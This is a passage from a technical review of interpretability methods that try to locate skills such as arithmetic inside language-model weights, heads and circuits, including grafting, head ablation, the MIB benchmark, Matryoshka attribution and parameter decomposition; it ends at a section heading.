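$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma_i} = (\theta_{\text{ft},i} - \theta_{\text{pre},i})\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

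This score is input-times-gradient applied to a weight, with the pretrained value as the baseline. Unlike a single attribution map, the search recomputes the gradient after every step, so a weight can lose its high score once other weights make it unnecessary.

The final masks contained at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. With the larger training sets, the grafted model kept more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task. On one set of reviews it scored 92.4%, against 92.3% for the fine-tuned model. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, it scored 84.7% against 88.0%. With the smaller training sets, it kept just under 95% on three tasks.

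These percentages include points that a model could get by guessing. QNLI has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. The graft kept 34.7 of the 38 points above that level, or 91%, which is still impressive for so few weights. Grafts of the same size did much worse when they used random weights or the weights that had changed the most.

However, grafting only locates a change, and most of the skill may lie in weights that didn't change. Suppose a pretrained model uses millions of weights to compute a number $s$ that is high for favourable reviews, but doesn't use $s$ in its answer. Fine-tuning raises one weight $w$ from 0 to 1, and the answer becomes $ws$. Grafting $w$ alone recovers the whole improvement, even though the other weights still compute $s$.

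A control experiment by Panigrahi and colleagues supports this reading. When they set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of to their pretrained values, the model failed, even with a mask that kept 90% of the weights. So the few thousand weights are sufficient only when combined with what RoBERTa learned in pretraining. Researchers usually can't graft a skill learned during pretraining, such as addition, because models that lack only that skill are rare.

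How compact the change is can also depend on the training procedure, even for the same task. Panigrahi and colleagues found small grafts after training with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not after training on a single task with AdamW, a widely used alternative. Small grafts reappeared when they penalised the total distance AdamW moved the weights.

### Overlap within a skill and between skills

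If a skill has a location, a search for it should find the same parts of the model whichever examples it uses. *Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that capabilities pass this test but individual facts don't. Its method extends Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons from one fact to a whole dataset. It uses integrated gradients to score each MLP neuron for every token of the correct answer, then averages the scores over tokens and problems. It keeps the neurons whose averages are unusually far from the mean in either direction.

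On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the method selected 0.14% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B. When Huang and colleagues repeated the search on each half of the dataset, the two selections overlapped by 96.42%. Across three models and five datasets, the overlap ranged from 84% to 98%. They also compared the neurons that Dai and colleagues' method found in GPT-J for five wordings of each fact. Those overlapped by only 37.3%, although the paper's introduction gives 27.5%.

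The two kinds of overlap are not comparable, because each half of GSM8K supplied an average over 800 problems, while each wording of a fact was a single prompt. Suppose a neuron's score averages 1 but typically varies by 10 between problems. Two single problems will often give very different scores, but the average over 800 problems varies by only about 0.35, so the two halves will give nearly the same result. High overlap between the halves means that the average is stable, and a method that consistently picked the wrong neurons would also achieve it. Both halves also contain the same style of question and solution, so neurons that respond to the style would appear in both selections.

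Another of their experiments comes closer to a fair comparison. They wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the answer to a sum and the other for Python code to compute it. The two versions of a sum shared 15.6% of neurons on average, while 7.3% were common to all the answer prompts and 8.6% to all the code prompts. This overlap across 1,000 different sums is some evidence that sums share neurons. But the prompts also shared the wording of the request, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the arithmetic.

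Unrelated skills should also be in different locations. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on eight datasets at once, the grafts for different tasks shared few weights, with slightly more overlap between similar tasks. Grafting one task's weights mostly helped that task and a few related ones. Sometimes the help went only one way, as when the weights for one test of recognising paraphrases improved performance on another such test, but not the reverse.

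Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks in five pretrained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The other five tested its use, such as naming a capital city or keeping track of which box holds an apple. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that can reproduce the model's behaviour. They ranked the connections with a version of integrated gradients and added them in order until the circuit had a faithfulness of at least 85%:

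$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m$ is the full model's performance on the task, and $m_\emptyset$ is its performance when every connection carries values from a contrasting prompt. $m_C$ is its performance when the circuit's connections carry the original values and all the others carry the contrasting ones.

The circuits were small: subject-verb agreement needed 0.71% of the connections on average, and naming the colour of an object needed 3.00%. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.11 across all pairs of tasks and 0.15 for pairs that both tested form. Two random circuits that each contained 1% of the connections would overlap by about 0.005, so the tasks share more connections than chance would predict, but there is no sign of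 a single set of connections for grammar.

The circuits shared few connections, but when tested, those for one task of form performed other tasks of form better than they performed tasks of use. The shared connections may be the most important ones, or different connections may be able to do similar work. A method that only compares which connections the circuits contain would miss this similarity in what they can do.

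These circuits are also small partly because of the contrasting prompt. For agreement, that prompt replaces "keys" with "key", so everything outside the circuit still processes an English sentence about a cabinet. The circuit has to carry only the information that the noun is plural, while the rest of the network supplies most of what the task requires, as it does with the grafts.

### What happens when researchers remove five attention heads

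In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters for attention heads whose removal would damage one skill and spare the others.

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so removing each one in turn would take 1,024 runs of a test set. Bair and colleagues removed random groups of heads instead and used a regression to work out which heads were responsible for the damage:

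$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The accuracy in run $i$ is $y_i$, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if that run removed head $j$ and 0 otherwise. The unknown $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from removing head $j$, $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. With only 100 runs, many different sets of $x_j$ would fit the data. The regression therefore penalises $\sum_j |x_j|$, which pushes most estimates to zero. This technique, called compressed sensing, works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

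Adding up the effects can hide redundancy. For maths in Llama 3.1 8B, each run removed about 2% of the heads, so any given pair was removed together in about one run in 2,500. If two heads backed each other up, 100 runs would almost never reveal it.

The heads the method did find had large effects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after Bair and colleagues removed the top five maths heads. The last column is the average across four tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge.

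| Model | GSM8K maths problems | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −22.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −40.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −31.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −23.3 | −0.2 |

Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K accuracy by only 6.0 points on average. Removing the five maths heads also lowered accuracy on a separate set of arithmetic questions, by 60.2 points. Replacing their outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36.3 points, so unfamiliar zero values explain little of the damage. This is good evidence that some heads are necessary for maths and fairly specific to it.

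Bair and colleagues also report that larger models localise skills more strongly, but the table doesn't support a general trend. The two larger Llama models lost about the same amount, and the largest Qwen model lost less than the smaller ones. On a test of writing short Python programs, the smallest Qwen model lost the most, at 49.0 points, while the largest lost 36.0.

The specificity depends partly on which heads they counted, because they filtered out the "universal heads" their searches found, which many tasks rely on. Removing one such head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered maths accuracy by 81.3 points, programming by 63.4 and the general tests by 37.9. Maths therefore depends on parts that are not specific to maths, as well as on the five heads in the table. Those five heads are also not enough on their own, since models that kept the heads for a task but lost most of the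 others did poorly.

Removing just two attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 35 points. Earlier research by Nikankin and colleagues, which Bair and colleagues cite, found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. The heads may only pass the numbers to the parts of the model that add them. In that case, removing them would ruin addition even though the adding happens elsewhere, so a head can be necessary for a skill without containing it.

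Huang and colleagues' removal test can't be used to study maths skill because the models had almost none to lose. Before they removed any neurons, Llama 2 7B scored 0.00% on GSM8K and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 0.38%. Their results on recognising emotions in text are more informative. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 17.63% to 3.38% when they removed the selected neurons, but only to 17.50% when they removed random ones. Removing a larger selection reduced accuracy to zero, which is worse than guessing, so the model may have stopped giving valid answers.

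### Removing heads can improve a skill

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for heads that make a model worse at a task. They tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on arithmetic, programming and two language tests. For each model and task, they removed each head individually and shortlisted the ten whose removal seemed to help most. They then tried removing every combination of one, two or three of those heads, 175 in all, and tested the best combination on questions that the search had not used.

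Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. SmolLM3 improved the most, from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic, and Llama 3.2 3B improved from 68.0% to 74.3%. The other gains were between 1.3 and 5.2 percentage points. Two of the programming gains amount to only eight or nine extra problems out of 500. Nguyen and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a different sample of questions would lead the search to the same heads.

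The larger gains indicate that a head's contribution to a skill can be negative, which complicates the idea of the parameters "behind" a skill. A ranking by absolute score would include a harmful head, although removing it would help. Hanna and colleagues rank connections this way because they want a complete account of how a model behaves on a task. Someone who wants the smallest set that preserves the skill would leave harmful parts out, and the resulting circuit could have a faithfulness above 1.

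### Three features in two dimensions

A part can help one task and harm another because it serves both. The superposition hypothesis, which Bair and colleagues associate with Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work, gives a reason to expect this throughout a network. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input such as "this word is a number". The features then have to share neurons, so the weights attached to those neurons serve several features at once.

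A small example with three features and two neurons shows how the sharing can work. Each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the neurons' values with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only $A$ is present, the neurons hold (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If $A$ and $B$ are both present, the neurons hold the sum of their directions, and the readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0 instead of the correct 1, 1 and 0, so sharing works well only if the features seldom occur together.

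Suppose two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, pass the two neurons' values to the layer that reads them. Both weights equal 1, so they leave the values unchanged. The table shows the readings for $A$, $B$ and $C$ after we delete one weight.

| Feature present | Both weights intact | $w_1$ deleted | $w_2$ deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $B$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
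| $C$ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Deleting $w_1$ erases $A$ and weakens $B$ and $C$ by a quarter. Deleting $w_2$ leaves $A$ intact but makes $B$ and $C$ impossible to tell apart. No choice of weights removes $B$ without also damaging $A$ or $C$. Even deleting $B$'s whole direction would reduce the readings for $A$ and $C$ to 0.75.

The attribution scores are exactly right in this example. When $B$ is present, weight-times-gradient for its reading is 0.25 for $w_1$ and 0.75 for $w_2$, and deleting either weight lowers the reading by exactly that weight's score. The scores can't isolate the weights for $B$ because no weight is used only for $B$, not because of saturation or a bad baseline.

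Removing the maths heads damaged other abilities less than we might expect if superposition were common. This doesn't rule out superposition, because a head contains many weights and can be mostly devoted to one purpose even if those weights are shared. The four general tests also cover only some of what a model can do, so they would probably not reveal whether the maths heads also helped with chess notation or Welsh.

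### The answer depends on the unit and on the definition of the skill

In Llama 3.1 8B, an attention head has about a million weights of its own, so five heads contain roughly 600 times as many weights as one of Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts. Even if maths depends on five heads, it could depend on all of their weights or only a few.

The number of individual weights a skill seems to need also depends on the coordinates used to write the model. As shown earlier, a head's value channels can be rotated without changing what the model computes. Suppose fine-tuning changes two neighbouring value weights by (1, 0), so a graft needs just one of them. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the same change is about (0.71, 0.71), and the graft needs both. Counting whole heads and neurons avoids this problem but locates the skill less precisely.

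The definition of the skill matters just as much. Bair and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to try to locate hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads seemed to hold all three subjects. Removing one of them reduced accuracy to about 25%, the same as guessing among four options. But it also reduced accuracy to that level on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, and barely affected other language tests. Bair and colleagues conclude that these heads may serve the format of the questions. Someone who had tested only hazardous knowledge could have mistaken them for the location of dangerous biology.

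The same risk applies to addition. Testing a model on "27 + 35 =" may identify the attention heads that fetch the two numbers, but word problems also require reading and planning. A small set found with one test may be incomplete for the other, though both could reasonably be called tests of arithmetic.

### Is a small set the only one?

A small set is easier to interpret if no other set would do as well. Bair and colleagues compared two ways of choosing heads, compressed sensing and removing heads one at a time. Removing the five heads chosen by each method reduced maths performance in Llama 3.1 8B by almost the same amount, 48.4 and 47.9 points. Yet with 100 runs, compressed sensing recovered on average only a third of the five heads that the other method ranked highest. They explain that two heads account for most of the effect and the remaining places go to heads of minor importance.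 But even for the top two heads, the overlap was only half.

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is further evidence that different sets of parameters can support the same skill. After ten passes through the training data, Llama 2 7B scored 25.75% on GSM8K when they trained only the neurons they had located, and 25.06% when they set those neurons to zero and trained everything else. The comparison is uneven, because the second version could change 99.85% of the weights, and training may have built the ability in a new place. But the model can clearly reach this level of performance without the located neurons, just as unlearning didn't depend on changing the planted region.

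Nguyen and colleagues use a simplified attention model to show why training need not settle the matter. The model has three heads and learns two tasks that disagree about an input $U$. The first task requires the model to ignore $U$, and the second requires it to add $aU$ to its output. Take $a = 2$. The model can't tell which task it is doing, so the best shared coefficient is 1, halfway between 0 and 2. The heads' contributions only have to add up to that coefficient:

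$$c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 1$$

The contributions could be (1, 0, 0), a third each, or (2, −1, 0). All three give the same predictions and the same loss, so the training objective doesn't determine where $U$ is handled.

They then prove that gradient descent from small random weights puts almost all of the coefficient for each feature in a single head, with each of the three heads equally likely. A trained model therefore has one head for $U$, which ablation could find, but if the model were retrained from new random weights, the coefficient for $U$ would end up in a different head two times out of three.

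The theory also accounts for cases where removing a head improves performance on a task. With probability $\tfrac49$, the head for $U$ handles neither of the other features that the tasks need. In that case, removing it cuts the average squared error on the first task from 1 to 0 and raises it on the second from 1 to 4. Nguyen and colleagues built the features into this model by hand and say that the theory may not explain such gains in real language models.

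In that model, each trained network has one set of parameters that holds the skill, and that set varies between training runs. Redundant parts, as in $\min(1, a+b)$, are a harder problem because two different sets can each be sufficient for the skill in the same network.

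## Do other ways of locating parameters do better?

Even if several sets of parts can support a skill, some methods may find smaller or more reliable sets than others. Researchers have usually tested each new method on tasks they chose themselves, so published results are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*).

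### A common test for circuits

The benchmark's main part scores methods for finding circuits. It has four tasks:

- **Naming the recipient.** The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".
- **Arithmetic.** The model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits, with the question worded in six ways.
- **Colour questions.** The model answers multiple-choice questions about an object whose colour the prompt has already given.
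- **School science.** The model answers multiple-choice questions in an easy set and a hard set.

The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and each task uses only the models that suit it. Llama got 96% of the additions right, while GPT-2 Small got none. The circuit results for arithmetic come only from Llama, because the remaining two models split numbers into separate digits.

A method must score every connection. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of connections, then the top 0.2%, and so on in ten steps up to 100%. At each step, it patches all the other connections with values from a contrasting prompt and calculates the same faithfulness ratio Hanna and colleagues used. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is", the contrasting prompt might be "The sum of 42 and 29 is", and performance is the logit of 91 minus the logit of 71. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit separates the two answers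 exactly as strongly as the full model does.

Mueller and colleagues summarise the ten results in two ways, where $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher if the chosen parts favour the right answer. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is lower if the circuit behaves like the full model, including its mistakes. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half. CPR is then 1, which looks perfect, but CMD is 0.5. CPR and CMD measure separately the two aims that conflicted over harmful attention heads. Leaving such heads out improves CPR but can worsen CMD.

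### Integrated gradients did well

Mueller and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, and two versions of integrated gradients. One version changes the embeddings of the whole prompt in five steps, from those of the contrasting prompt to those of the original, and the network computes everything else. The other moves the activations of each layer separately, so a model with 32 layers needs 160 gradient computations instead of five.

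They also trained a small model to use a circuit they had specified, and checked how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. The last column below gives each ranking's precision, measured as in LACUNA, where 0.5 is chance.

| | Recipient, Qwen 2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B (CMD) | Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B (CMD) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
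| Patching each connection | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |

The first version of integrated gradients had the best average on both CPR and CMD, and the second was the most accurate on the known circuit. On arithmetic, a ranking that failed completely below 1% of the connections and worked perfectly above that would have a CMD of about 0.01, so both versions must have found small circuits that reproduce Llama's preference for the right sum. Averaging the gradient helped most where a single gradient did poorly, as with Qwen, but it did not help on the hard science questions.

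Patching each connection separately gives its exact effect, yet it ranked the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also note that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, the same problem redundancy causes for ablation.

These results are the best evidence for gradient attribution inside language models, but they concern connections between components. A connection is one component's contribution to another's input, and it has no weights of its own. A perfect circuit for addition would show that a certain MLP block uses the output of a certain head, but not which of the block's millions of weights matter. The methods did worse on finer units. When Mueller and colleagues scored single dimensions of the components' output vectors, the CMD for arithmetic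 was 0.18 with integrated gradients and 0.28 with a single gradient. They blame this partly on their measure of size, which counts a unit as if it included all its outgoing connections.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, the entries that improved the circuits combined the scores of several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable.

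### Looking for the carried one

The other part of the benchmark is about where a model represents a single intermediate result, such as the 1 that people carry in 17+25. The test copies part of an internal vector from "30+47=", which needs no carry in the units column, into a run on "17+25=". If that part represents the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search uses many such swaps to learn which directions of a vector to copy. It produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at Llama's best layer. A mask over the vector's ordinary dimensions reached 58%. A mask over the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite the vector as a few active features, reached 55%. In Gemma-2 2B, none of these methods exceeded 44%.

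The methods may have failed because they missed the location of the carry, or because the model doesn't carry digits the way schoolchildren do and there is no such location to find. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it checks the location and the assumed procedure together.

### Learning a ranking instead of calculating one

Mask learning found more of Chang and colleagues' planted sentences than integrated gradients did. However, users have to tune the strength of the penalty that keeps the mask small, and each run produces a mask of only one size, so finding circuits of ten sizes requires training ten masks.

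Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns a single ranking for every size at once. It gives each component $j$ one adjustable score $s_j$ and leaves the model's own weights alone. Training works as follows:

1. Set all the scores to zero.
2. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep, between 1 and one less than the total.
3. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$.
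4. Run the model on a prompt, giving each component a blend of its own value and its value on a contrasting prompt. A mask value of 0.8 means 80% of the first and 20% of the second.
5. Measure how strongly the masked model prefers the right answer, differentiate that with respect to the scores, and adjust them to increase it.
6. Repeat from step 2 with a new budget and a new pair of prompts.

Step 3 uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ and one number $c_k$, shared by all the components:

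$$\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j \alpha_j = k$$

Suppose four components have scores of 3, 0, 0 and −3. With a budget of 2, $c_k$ is 0 and the mask values are 0.95, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05. With a budget of 1, $c_k$ is about −1.94 and the mask values fall to 0.74, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. The components keep the same order, and each one's mask value rises with the budget, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones. After training, the scores give a fixed ranking, and a circuit of any size consists of the top-ranked components.

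### The first step is integrated gradients

Matryoshka attribution is closely related to the gradient methods it competes with. All the scores are zero at the start, so with $N$ components every mask value is $t = k/N$. Let $G_j(t)$ be the input-times-gradient score of component $j$ in a model where every component is blended in this proportion, with the contrasting prompt as the baseline. The first change to $s_j$ is proportional to

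$$t(1-t)\,\big(G_j(t) - \bar{G}(t)\big)$$

The factor $t(1-t)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The average score $\bar{G}$ appears because the budget is fixed, so raising one component's mask value must lower the others. A single step on a single budget is therefore input-times-gradient with the average subtracted.

The budget is random, so $t$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected first step is then

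$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,\big(G_j(t) - \bar{G}(t)\big)\, dt$$

This is integrated gradients with the average subtracted and more weight on the middle of the path than on its ends. Arora and colleagues show that another distribution of budgets would weight the path evenly. Their proof assumes ordinary gradient descent, but their default optimiser is Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of that score's gradient. With Adam's usual settings, the first step depends only on whether a component's effect is above or below average, not on its size.

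The two methods differ from the second step on, because the masks then depend on the scores. For example, a model might output $\min(1, a+b) + 0.4\,d$, where each part has the value 1 when present. Integrated gradients gives $a$ and $b$ a score of 0.5 each and $d$ a score of 0.4, so the two highest-scoring parts are $a$ and $b$, which together produce an output of 1. But $a$ and $d$ together produce 1.4, because $b$ adds nothing once $a$ is present. A loss on the masked model favors keeping $d$ with either $a$ or $b$ over keeping both $a$ and $b$, but it is the same whichever of the two is kept with $d$.

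Arora and colleagues also measured how much the repeated steps contribute. In a test that ranked attention heads and MLP blocks, their method had an average CPR of 2.06. With the learning switched off, its CPR fell to 1.33, almost the same as integrated gradients with 10 steps (1.30). Training for ten times as long raised the method's CPR to 2.30.

### What a score of 5.6 means

On the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 5.6 for connections, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in this measure. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can hide failure at another. The average also gives half its weight to circuits that keep more than half of the connections, although small circuits are the interesting ones. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 just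 because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 across those larger circuits.

They therefore added a measure called compactness. It is how often a circuit prefers the right answer to the contrasting one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. The table gives averages over twelve combinations of task and model. Expected Gradients is a form of integrated gradients that needs less computation because it computes one gradient per prompt, at a random point on the path, instead of several at fixed points. The two methods agree when averaged over many prompts.

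| | Heads and blocks: CPR | Heads and blocks: compactness | Connections: CPR | Connections: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Hard Concrete mask | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.59 | 0.83 |

Integrated gradients matches the learned ranking on compactness for heads and blocks, and beats it for connections. Sampling small budgets more often closes most of the gap for connections but lowers CPR somewhat. The learned ranking's large advantage on the leaderboard therefore doesn't come from finding the smallest circuits that give the right answer.

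A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the winning circuits separate the right answer from the contrasting one several times as strongly as the full model does. They can do so by leaving out parts that favour the wrong answer. By the definitions above, CMD can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1, so these circuits have an average CMD of at least 4.6, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits. The winning circuits therefore describe the model's behaviour poorly, even though they strongly favour the right answer.

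This results from the objective, which can be changed. When Arora and colleagues instead trained the scores to minimise the distance from the full model, the average CPR across ten tasks fell from 1.67 to 0.96, close to the full model's value of 1, and compactness stayed at 0.52. Their method fits Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to optimise directly for the question of interest, but the quality of the answer depends on the question that the researcher writes into the loss.

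A ranking can preserve the right answer very strongly, and so have a high CPR, yet miss the neurons that other evidence points to. Feucht and colleagues had used interventions to identify MLP neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that matter for addition and for sums with hours, weekdays and months. Arora and colleagues checked whether each method ranked those neurons highly. Their own method did as well as integrated gradients or better, but only after they changed one of Adam's settings. With the usual setting it did no better than chance, and neither did two older kinds of learned mask. Yet on addition those two masks had CPRs of 3.33 and 3.55 for MLP neurons, compared with 0.99 for integrated gradients.

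### Where the methods disagree

Matryoshka attribution's learned ranking and the weaker gradient methods largely agree about attention heads. Arora and colleagues found that they disagree mainly about MLP blocks. Expected Gradients, direct patching and the other learned masks come closer than the weaker gradient methods to Matryoshka attribution's ranking of the MLP blocks.

This is a problem for anyone who uses a single gradient to look for stored knowledge or arithmetic, since researchers often look for both in MLP layers. The rankings seem more reliable for attention heads. The rankings for addition, subtraction and sums with months all place the same two heads, in layers 15 and 16 of Llama, near the top. Nikankin and colleagues had already linked these heads to arithmetic. A ranking learned on one of these tasks also works well on the others, which suggests that it captures more than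 the format of one prompt.

Results also depend on what replaces a removed component. When Arora and colleagues set components to zero instead of patching them, the best gradient methods did much worse, while the learned ranking still did well. A gradient averaged along the path to a contrasting prompt carries little information about the path to zero.

Researchers used Expected Gradients and a learned mask separately to select 1% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, aiming to change one trained behaviour. The Expected Gradients selection cut the model's instruction-following score from 74.7 to 47.5, while the learned mask's selection cut it only to 71.7.

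Learning the ranking does not take much more computation than integrating gradients. For heads and blocks, Matryoshka attribution used 500 backward passes per task, while integrated gradients with 10 steps used 1,000 to 10,000 and Expected Gradients used 100 to 1,000. Patching every head and block separately took at least 63,000 forward passes. Training masks of many sizes with older methods took about 50 times as much computation as one Matryoshka run. These figures exclude the runs needed to tune the learning rate, a setting that gradient methods don't have.

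### Splitting the weights into simpler pieces

Every method so far ranks units that the architecture supplies, such as heads, neurons or rows of weights. If a skill uses a bit of many such units, no ranking of them will isolate it. Parameter decomposition instead looks for better units within the weights. A small matrix shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

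For the input (1, 1), the first piece outputs (4, 4) and the second outputs (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), the first outputs (0, 0) and the second outputs (2, −2). Each input needs only one piece but uses all four of the original weights. For the first output number, weight-times-gradient gives the top row scores of 3 and 1 on the first input and 3 and −1 on the second. The sizes of the scores are the same for both inputs, so they don't show that each input uses a different piece.

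Each piece has rank one, meaning it reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output. Rotating a head's value channels also preserves these pieces, while it changes the scores of single weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split every weight matrix of a small language model in this way. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so features that share neurons can each have a piece of their own. Training adjusts the pieces towards four goals:

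- **They add up.** The sum of the pieces is the original matrix, so the decomposition describes the actual weights.
- **Few are needed.** On any one input, as few pieces as possible matter to the output.
- **The others can go.** Removing the unneeded pieces, in full or in part and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- **Each is simple.** A piece does as little computation as possible.

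The third goal is the hardest to check. Suppose 20 pieces seem unneeded on some input, but ten of them each add 1 to a logit and the other ten each subtract 1. Removing all 20 leaves the logit unchanged, so they would pass a test that only removes them all together. But removing a random half typically shifts the logit by about 2, and removing only the ten positive pieces lowers it by 10.

Three versions of the method have dealt with this differently. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025 and used gradient attributions to estimate which pieces mattered on each input. These attributions estimate the effect of a small change to one piece, but the third goal involves removing many pieces at once, where saturation and cancellation can make gradients badly wrong. The next version, stochastic parameter decomposition, instead actually removes random combinations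 of pieces and penalises any change in the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as more scalable than the first version, though nobody had applied it to a whole language model. Their own version searches for the most damaging combination, such as the ten positive pieces above, instead of drawing one at random.

They applied it to a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that it beat transcoders, simpler networks trained to imitate a layer, on the trade-off between using few pieces and reproducing the model's output. People could recognise the role of most pieces. In the attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads. If larger models are organised the same way, heads would be the wrong unit for describing the skill, even if a method listed five maths heads.

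They also traced how pieces interact when the model chooses a gendered pronoun or closes a bracket, and edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The edit is a better test than a ranking because they had to say in advance what it would do. They present it as a proof of concept.

The method is still far from isolating skills in current models. Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the decomposed model. GPT-2 Small, which is nearly twice as large as the decomposed model, failed every addition in the benchmark, so researchers probably can't yet use the decomposition to study arithmetic. An attribution method examines one task at a time, whereas a decomposition has to be trained for the whole model before anyone can use it to study a single skill. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that treating the pieces as the network's true mechanisms assumes that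 such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

### Choosing the location during training

Cloud and colleagues (2024) avoid the search altogether. Their method, gradient routing, decides in advance where a model will learn something. In its simplest form, each training example $x$ comes with a mask $m(x)$ that determines which parameters it may change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

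Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L(x)$ is the loss on the example. If the mask is 1 for a chosen tenth of the parameters and 0 for the rest, the example can train only that tenth. LACUNA used the same principle to plant its details. Masking uses the gradient for its intended purpose, updating the weights, so it avoids the problems with reading the gradient as a measure of importance.

The method can't locate parameters in a model that someone else has already trained. It also needs labels that identify which examples belong to the skill. Facts about named people are easy to label, but addition is harder because sums appear in receipts, recipes and football reports, and the rest of the network can learn addition from any sum left unlabelled.

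The restriction can also weaken learning, as it did with LACUNA's smaller masks. A chosen location doesn't automatically stay isolated, because the rest of the network can come to depend on it, as happened in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment.

### Cost, scale and the three tests

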